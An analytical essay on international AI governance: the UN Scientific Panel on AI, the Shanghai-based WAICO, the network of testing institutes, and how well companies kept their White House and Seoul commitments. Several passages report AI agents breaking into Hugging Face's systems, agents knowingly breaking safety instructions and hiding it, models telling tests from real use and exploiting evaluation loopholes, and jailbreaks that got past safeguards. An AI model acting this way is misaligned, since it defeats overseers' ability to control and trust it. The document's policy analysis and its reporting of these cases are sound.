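National regulators would inspect the companies, and the organisation would check that the regulators were doing their job. This should keep most commercial secrets within each country, and a small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies for it. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. A company in an uncertified country would then lose foreign customers even if it didn't care about the standards.

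Trade penalties often fail because each government hopes that another will impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of the certificate. Every certified country would then already have the ban in its law, so a government would have to act to avoid punishing a violator. Some shipping rules already work this way. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims.

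They admit that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left. It would also be hard to enforce at the border. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a model reaches its users over the internet, and a customs officer can't tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

The lack of agreed standards may be a bigger problem. ICAO's auditors know fairly well what competent supervision of an airline looks like. Trager and colleagues would start certifying only once countries had agreed on minimum standards for AI. As long as tests can't establish that a model is safe, a certificate would mostly show that a regulator had followed the right procedure. Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, because they expect arms control to take longer.

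### CERN and pooled research

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that few of them could have afforded alone. Member states share the cost roughly in line with national income. CERN sets no standards for others to follow, but it attracts physicists from many countries by offering shared accelerators they can't find elsewhere.

Ho and colleagues use CERN and ITER, the international fusion project in France, as models for their proposed AI Safety Project. But CERN's founders could share everything because particle physics offered little to sell and few military secrets. CERN's convention bans military work and requires the organization to make its results public. An AI safety laboratory could not publish a reliable way to break a model's safeguards, and some of its other findings would be worth a lot of money to a company.

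CERN also owns the best machines in its field, whereas companies own the best AI models and most of the computers that train them. A public laboratory would have to borrow those models or spend heavily to build its own, then spend again when they fell behind, while an accelerator stays useful for decades. Pooled money might go further on problems that don't require the newest model, such as designing tests whose results don't depend on how the questions are worded.

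## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Governments already had a scientific assessment of AI when they created the UN Panel. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit led to the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition was published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A team of more than 30 people wrote the text, and Yoshua Bengio, the sole chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on a draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. The writers made no policy recommendations.

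The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only risks from the most capable AI, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work, it leaves out privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition discussed. Pouget and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2024, but they wanted governments to help write the UN's report, whereas governments have no part in writing the Panel's.

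### How the UN chose its experts

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call that autumn. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to the *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them for three-year terms. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* specifies that the posts are unpaid.

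The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the Panel and the planned dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

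The complaint about regulation is weak, because the Panel cannot set rules. The concern about competition is easier to understand. Most leading AI companies are American, so if other governments used the Panel's findings to demand limits, those limits would fall mainly on American firms. The objection also matters more than the 117 to 2 vote suggests, because the Panel can affect companies through governments, and the government with the most power over frontier companies opposes the Panel in its present form.

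Other countries raised narrower points. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

### Who sits on the Panel

The table sorts the members by field, using the short biographies in the Panel's *Panel Members* as of September 2026. It lists each person only under the field most prominent in their biography, and doesn't account for any training the biography leaves out.

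| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and data science | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Children's rights online | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |
| Sociology, political science, game theory or law | 0 |

The economist is Leslie Teo, a former chief economist at GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, who now leads work on developing a Southeast Asian language model. Some people could fit in two rows. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online at the London School of Economics, does work close to sociology, and Aleksandra Korolova is a professor of both computer science and public affairs at Princeton. But even if a few people were moved, about four in five members would still be technical specialists.

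Twenty-six members work mainly at universities and seven at companies. Four of the seven work at large American technology firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The other three are at Sberbank, a Russian bank; Multiverse Computing, a quantum software company; and CoastGIS, whose chief executive sits on the Panel. Another four members work for public or non-profit organisations. The journalist Maria Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler and also teaches at Columbia University. Two biographies give no current employer. None of the members' biographies mentions OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

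The members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women. Their workplaces are less widely spread than their nationalities. Eight hold posts at universities in the United States, although only two are listed as American. Hoda Heidari, the member from Iran, for example, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University.

The expert agency described earlier would employ AI researchers, economists, sociologists, game theorists and political scientists. The Panel has many AI researchers, one economist and, judging by its members' biographies, nobody from the other three fields. The UN could probably have found such people. The senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, though these advisers only comment on drafts.

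A panel that summarises research needs game theorists less than an agency that advises companies on releases does, because it doesn't have to predict how a rival will respond to its advice. But the UN Panel also writes about jobs, democracy and the concentration of power. At the launch of its first report, Bengio said that research on AI's effects on society often needs social scientists in particular, according to a United Nations transcript. The Panel may consult outside experts, so it could fill some of these gaps before the members' terms end in February 2029.

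### The mandate and the preliminary report

The Panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It can also publish shorter briefs on subjects of its choice, form working groups and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. UN staff provide support but don't direct the research or approve the findings. Members must disclose conflicts of interest.

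The Panel's members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026 and first met in person in Madrid in April. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, which Ressa said the members had written in about a month and a half.

The Panel's main warning is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal on their own) will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

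Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. Some companies hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and no outsider verifies it. The Panel wrote that without rigorous independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

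It also documented how few organisations make the important decisions. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of these models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who wait for firm proof of a harm may lose the chance to prevent it. The evidence about jobs, for example, is unclear. One study found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel took this as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, but differences between the studies could also explain part of the gap.

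Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it. The members said they broadly agreed with the report, without endorsing every point. The need for agreement makes the findings harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it also means that a company planning for the worst case would need other sources.

### The Geneva dialogue and the first brief

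Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. One asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where governments would receive the report.

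She was referring to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is open to every UN member and to companies, academics and civil society groups, who can share practices and discuss how to make national approaches more compatible. The Panel provides the evidence and the Dialogue discusses policy, but neither is a regulatory or enforcement body, so neither can require anything of a company. Governments that want rules have to make them at home or negotiate them separately. The Panel will prepare its next annual report for the second session, which is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Frontier companies will probably have released several new models by then.

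A thematic brief can appear sooner. The first came out on 21 September, about a month after OpenAI published its own account of how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Loss of control means people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

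The Panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If agents can understand a safeguard and plan around it, adding more safeguards of the same kind may not help. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it warned that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

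The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* also notes that one company's failure can affect other companies and other countries, and that nobody working alone sees enough of these failures to spot every pattern. This is a good reason to share incident reports internationally, as airlines and nuclear operators do. The Panel did not recommend this, but it listed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

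This distinction is hard to maintain in public. The UN's news service ran the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (reproduced by Global Issues, 2026), although the Panel's brief had made no recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which most people would call a recommendation, if a vague one.

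Guterres supported the brief and encouraged experts from frontier companies and testing institutes to engage with the Panel. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that 22 countries declared on the same day that AI must remain under human direction. The declaration can't be counted as a response to the brief, since governments must have drafted it beforehand. Guterres also noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

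### Whether companies have listened

Neither the Panel's publications nor the articles about it cited here name a company that changed a practice because of the Panel. However, the first report is only three months old, and a company might have made a change without announcing it.

At the July launch, a Canadian journalist asked whether companies were willing to listen, and what the Panel would do if they weren't. Neither co-chair named a company that was willing. Ressa said the Panel could supply the facts, and that if governments didn't act on them, citizens would have to demand action. Bengio pointed out that other people do make recommendations. Both described influencing companies through politics rather than persuading them directly.

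OpenAI changed some practices after the Hugging Face incident, which it called a "warning shot". In August, it said it was investing significantly more computing power in monitoring its models' written reasoning, so that it could intervene sooner when they misbehaved. The obvious cause is the incident itself, since the Panel's brief came out weeks after this announcement.

Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In both cases the evidence concerned a company's own product. The Panel mostly summarises research that companies can already read, and some of the most useful evidence comes from the companies themselves. For its September brief, the Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the evaluation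 group METR, and wider research. The Panel can still tell a company something new by combining evidence from several firms, but only if those firms disclose enough.

### Is it too far from governments?

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. He says that too much government involvement damages the science, but that governments may consider a panel's findings irrelevant if they have no connection to it. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

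Bengio replies that facts and preferences should be kept apart because mixing them distorts the truth. He cites the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, and says that people who had seen it advised the UN to separate the two. The separation has also helped the Panel work fast enough to publish a report less than five months after its appointment, which would have been impossible if 193 governments had to approve the text.

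Oweke is right about the drawback, though. A government that approves a climate summary line by line cannot easily disown it later, whereas any minister can dismiss the Panel's report as the opinion of 40 individuals. The Panel's independence has not won over the United States either. One possible compromise is to let governments suggest questions and comment on drafts in public, while the members alone decide what the text says.

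He is also concerned about the Panel's independence from companies, which almost all governments wanted. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. These four cannot control a report that needs broad agreement, and they may understand how models are built better than most of their colleagues. But disclosing an interest doesn't stop a member from softening a passage about their employer. The ozone treaty's technology panel can exclude a member with a conflict of interest from a subject by a three-quarters vote. The UN Panel's *FAQ* mentions no such power, and Oweke notes that the founding resolution did not say how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The members could adopt a similar rule, and publishing it would meet part of Britain's request.

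### Is it as scientific as it claims?

The Panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions, and that one of the Panel's assumptions is that AI should spread quickly to poorer countries. The members warn that a few companies hold too much power, but also discuss ways to attract private investment in AI infrastructure. A country might build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The members also mention that a Global Fund on AI may help, but McNeil worries that technology companies would pay for it and deepen the dependence.

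The Panel did address this problem, writing that countries relying on foreign models and infrastructure may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. It also said that a country can keep sensitive data at home by using a model that anyone can download, and that the developer can't later withdraw it. The drawback is that other people can remove the model's safeguards. Besides, the General Assembly asked the Panel to study opportunities as well as risks, and many developing countries want more access to AI. McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power and data, but the Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to make such recommendations.

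In discussing languages and cultures that AI serves badly, the Panel writes that "proactive investment is needed". Ressa said that the report's strongest directional claim was about moving from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them. These ideas may be sensible, but evidence alone cannot establish them, because they also depend on what people value. The Panel could state the value judgement each time, for example "if governments want more languages to be represented, they will need to invest". It would also be better placed to examine how investment creates dependence if it had more than one economist and at least one political scientist.

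### No way into the laboratories

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, thinks the UN gets involved with AI at the wrong stage. It studies how AI affects people, but it has no technical staff who can examine models where companies build them. Britain and the United States do have such staff, and the major companies voluntarily let them test models. Accascina asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. He points to 2026, when the US government affected people everywhere by suspending Anthropic's most capable model and then authorising its release to about a hundred American institutions.

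He proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing resources such as the UN's International Computing Centre. Companies would be invited to extend their existing voluntary agreements with the British and American governments to include the unit. He thinks they have reasons to accept, because a test result that the whole world trusts would be more valuable to them than one from two governments, and might spare them a different set of tests in every country. He answers the objection that the idea is politically impossible by saying that people could have said the same of nuclear inspections in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency opened.

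The nuclear precedent is encouraging but not a close match. Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the United States objects even to a UN panel that only writes reports. It is unlikely to welcome UN staff in American laboratories, and a company that depends on Washington for export permission has a reason to turn them away. Money is another obstacle. At the briefing where the Panel presented its report, Guterres complained that UN members do not always pay their contributions in full or on time. Qualified testers are expensive, and companies would have little use for a certificate from a unit that lacked them.

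An easier first step would be for national testing institutes to act as the trusted intermediaries that Pouget and colleagues suggested and pass some of their test results to the Panel. Countries without an institute would then learn something from tests they could not run themselves. The institutes would need permission from their governments and the companies, but the UN would not need access to any laboratory.

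## The Shanghai organisation and the network of testing institutes

The testing institutes have the technical staff that the UN Panel lacks, but only ten jurisdictions belong to their network. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has almost four times as many members and has announced no plans to test models. Its founders mainly want to spread AI to countries that have little of it.

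### How WAICO began

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai. Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026. But no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

Of the 29 countries that signed that day, twelve were Asian and ten African. The other seven were Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe, and Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela in Latin America. The full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from Supercar Blondie, a site better known for cars, matches the Asian and African totals. 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam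 signed two weeks later. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every member of the European Union are missing from these lists.

In November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement. By then there were 38 founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), and China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation started. Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two.

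The agreement covers WAICO's structure, decision procedures and membership rules. Russia's foreign ministry has published the text, but the press accounts cited here don't describe WAICO's organs, voting rules or funding. If China pays most of the budget and appoints the staff, a small member will find it hard to get a critical report about a Chinese company onto the agenda, even if every country has one vote.

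### What the founders want it to do

WAICO's priority is to help developing countries build and use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI governance. These plans come from a report by China's state broadcaster, reproduced in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). According to the same report, joining will not place unnecessary constraints on countries' AI development.

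Members also intend to harmonise technical standards, make different AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a regional communications body, and six of its members signed the agreement. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, also lists common approaches to safe development among the aims, for civilian purposes only, so WAICO, like the UN Panel, will leave out military AI.

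China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Even if all of them went to WAICO's other 37 members, each country would get an average of about 27 places a year. That could help a small regulator in Lesotho a lot, but it would do little to reduce Indonesia's shortage of engineers.

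### A forum for countries left out elsewhere

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Many of WAICO's members have not had one. In 2024, about a hundred states belonged to none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN.

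Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how WAICO differs from what already existed. They compared fifteen AI governance texts and institutions and scored how much each one emphasised various principles, from 0 to 1. They then combined five of these scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

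WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue together scored 0, and the network of testing institutes scored −1. The network also scored 0 for emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it were the only two of the fifteen that both had open membership and leaned strongly towards sovereignty and development.

The formula is slightly lopsided, because a body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 rather than 0. Guey and colleagues also judged WAICO by its early statements of intent but several other bodies by negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Still, the team published its scores and made predictions before anyone had signed.

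They predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, would set no political test for members, and would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to shared democratic values. The first prediction has clearly come true. The second seems to have as well, since the members range from Brazil to Belarus. Only three of the first 29 signatories (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) had joined the Global Partnership, which is consistent with the third.

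Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and then take it to larger forums such as the UN. That could be useful, because a company would find it harder to ignore 38 governments asking for models that work in Swahili than Kenya asking alone.

### An instrument of Chinese influence

China proposed WAICO, hosts it, keeps the official copy of the agreement and ratified it first. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape global technology governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an organisation can support the UN in its founding text and still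 compete with the UN for the attention of developing countries.

Influence could also come through trade. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so a programme that encourages open-source AI would help those models spread. Engineers who train on Chinese models will probably keep using them, and technical standards written in Shanghai may suit Chinese products. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would also help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

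The other members are not necessarily being fooled. Kazakhstan says it joined to gain access to shared expertise and narrow the technology gap, and it can accept Chinese training while buying American software. According to the state broadcaster's report, membership does not affect cooperation with third parties. I expect WAICO to be both a forum and an instrument of influence, and its voting rules and budget will show which role matters more. An early test will be whether it publishes something that embarrasses a Chinese company.

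### What WAICO could ask of companies

WAICO's matchmaking role lets it offer companies introductions to buyers. Suppose the health ministries of Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all want a model that can help nurses in rural clinics. WAICO could introduce them only to suppliers that had published safety tests in Portuguese, Indonesian and Swahili. A company that wanted the contracts would then run the tests. WAICO would be offering a benefit with a condition attached rather than trying to persuade companies, and no country would need to pass a law.

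Chinese companies would be the easiest to reach. Their government already requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and it could share some of the results with WAICO's members. American companies would be harder to reach because WAICO includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, which are all under American sanctions. Cautious lawyers might advise these companies to avoid WAICO altogether.

WAICO is much less likely to ask a company to delay a powerful model. Its members joined to get more AI sooner and were told that membership would bring no unnecessary constraints.

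### The testing network and its change of name

The network of testing institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only country on both the network's list and WAICO's.

The network has no treaty, and its members mainly compare methods. For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Anyone can download that model, so they needed no permission. The institutes found small differences in how each set up a test could change the results. Later exercises covered whether safeguards work in languages other than English and how to test AI agents.

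This work is slow, but it affects whether companies listen to the institutes. If the British and Japanese institutes test the same model and get different results, its developer can believe whichever it prefers.

The word "safety" gradually disappeared from the institutes' names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under an administration that wanted it to help American companies compete as well as test for threats to national security. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what the members do together, and it probably also made it easier for the United States to stay. Companies can agree that their models need measuring even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

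### How an institute gets a model before release

In most cases an institute has to ask companies for access to their models. In August 2024, for example, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Companies usually provide a nearly finished model through a remote connection and keep the weights themselves. Sometimes they also provide a version with the safeguards switched off, so the institute can see what the model could do for someone who got around them.

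The testers then look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. They may also check how well the model works on its own over long tasks, and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards. They send their findings privately to the company, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The institute may publish a summary that leaves out commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

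The first joint American and British test of this kind was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known techniques got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, as they had with other companies' models. The institutes published their report in November 2024, about a month after Anthropic released the model. They said they had limited time and resources, and they did not judge whether the model was safe.

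### What companies changed

The clearest evidence that this testing changes safeguards comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. OpenAI said the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The centre had studied an early version, but it found these flaws in the released product, so customers may have been exposed until the fix.

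Britain's institute concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and better-trained filters. Anthropic gave both governments' testers access to several versions of its safeguards. One of their findings led Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of blocking a single technique. The company also said that testers found more with continuing access than in a single check before a launch.

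In these cases the companies named the testers, the problem and the change, which is much stronger evidence than exists for WAICO or the UN Panel. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves and had little reason to mention advice they had rejected. Neither company reported delaying a release because of what the institutes found.

Several other models released in 2025 had extra safeguards against biological weapons, but it is harder to credit the institutes with those. Bengio and colleagues don't say who did the testing that prompted the safeguards, and companies also test their own models.

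### Late and refused access

Several leading companies agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies had not given Britain's institute that access, though Google DeepMind had provided some. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thought testing before release was a good idea but very hard to put into practice.

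Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the institutes early access later that year, so some of the delay may have been practical. A new institute needs secure computers, and a company's lawyers need to know who will see its secrets. The network could answer Clegg's objection if ten jurisdictions accepted each other's results, because a company would then only have to go through one set of tests.

An institute can test a model without permission once the company has published the weights. In September 2025 the American centre tested DeepSeek's models this way and published a harsh assessment, which found them less secure than leading American models. By then the models were in use around the world. The centre was blunter in public about a Chinese company than it had been about the American companies it relied on for access. DeepSeek's models may have deserved the criticism, but an outsider can't easily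 tell how much of the difference in tone came from the test results.

### Does technical competence persuade?

Testing seems to persuade companies to fix flaws. When a tester shows OpenAI's engineers how an attacker could take over a session, they can repeat the attack themselves, so they don't need to share the tester's politics or opinion of AI to be convinced. A company that spends a day on the repair loses almost no ground to its rivals and avoids the embarrassment of a customer finding the flaw first.

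It is harder to persuade a company to withhold a model because it is too dangerous to release. The evidence is usually less certain, and better testing doesn't remove the fear of losing sales to a rival. I know of no public case in which a company abandoned a model on an institute's advice.

Even in the successful cases, companies may not have acted on persuasion alone. The American centre belongs to a government that buys AI, controls exports and, in 2026, temporarily suspended Anthropic's most capable model. A company might fix a flaw quickly because the flaw is serious, or because it wants good relations with that government. Britain's institute has less power behind it, so OpenAI's response to its reports is better evidence that an institute's competence can influence companies.

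Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. To deal with this, an institute needs more time and a closer look at how the model works, and the company must consent to both.

A company that grants access as a favour can choose which model to share, how many days to allow and whether to include a version without safeguards, and it can also stop granting access. The director of an institute that publishes a damaging report may worry about not being invited back, even if the company has made no threat. Nuclear operators also receive their reviews in private, but if an American operator ignores a bad one, a regulator can shut its plant.

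Each institute could protect itself a little by publishing a simple record of when a company gave it access to each major model, for how long, and whether testers could test the model without safeguards. The record would reveal no secrets, and customers could see which companies had refused. If all ten members published this record in the same form, a company could not punish one institute for its candour without looking bad in the other nine jurisdictions.

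## What companies did with their promises in Washington and Seoul

Testing institutes depend on companies' goodwill, as do the public promises companies have made to governments since 2023. Researchers have compared many of those promises with what the companies later published, and these comparisons are the best measurements so far of what persuasion achieves in AI.

### The White House commitments

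In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and eight others, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024. (The White House Accord of 2026 is a separate document.)

The commitments were three pages long and did not name anyone to check them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Two researchers separately answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Their answers matched 76% of the time, and they settled the rest in discussion with their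 co-authors.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight promises also varied widely:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
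| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and so had no such content to mark. The eight that made them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

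Wang and colleagues gave at least ten of the sixteen companies a score of zero for the security of model weights. The exact number depends on Palantir, which gets zero in their summary and full marks in their table of results.

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute. No company got credit for supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI.

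### Why silence counts as failure

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence that it had done what it promised. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure what companies both did and chose to disclose.

This matters most for the security of model weights. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and then score the same as a company with no security. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. That is better evidence of neglect, because such rewards only work if outsiders know about them.

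Other choices pushed the scores up. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Real performance could therefore be better or worse than 53%.

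Wang and colleagues defend counting silence as failure because the companies made their promises in public and could easily reveal more. At least one company had published evidence on each part of the promise about model weights, so a need for secrecy can't fully excuse the others' silence. The companies' own claims weren't always reliable. Salesforce said its reward programme for reporting flaws helped meet the commitments, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

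### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories were more international than those in Washington and included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main promises. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and publish a safety framework explaining how it would respond if a model reached those thresholds. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

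That last promise is much more demanding than anything in the White House text because a company that keeps it could lose its place in the market, but each company sets its own thresholds.

Publishing a framework was an easier promise to keep. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, so three fifths of the signatories had published one within ten months of the summit. Zhang and colleagues give the same number for December 2025, and so does Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) for September 2026.

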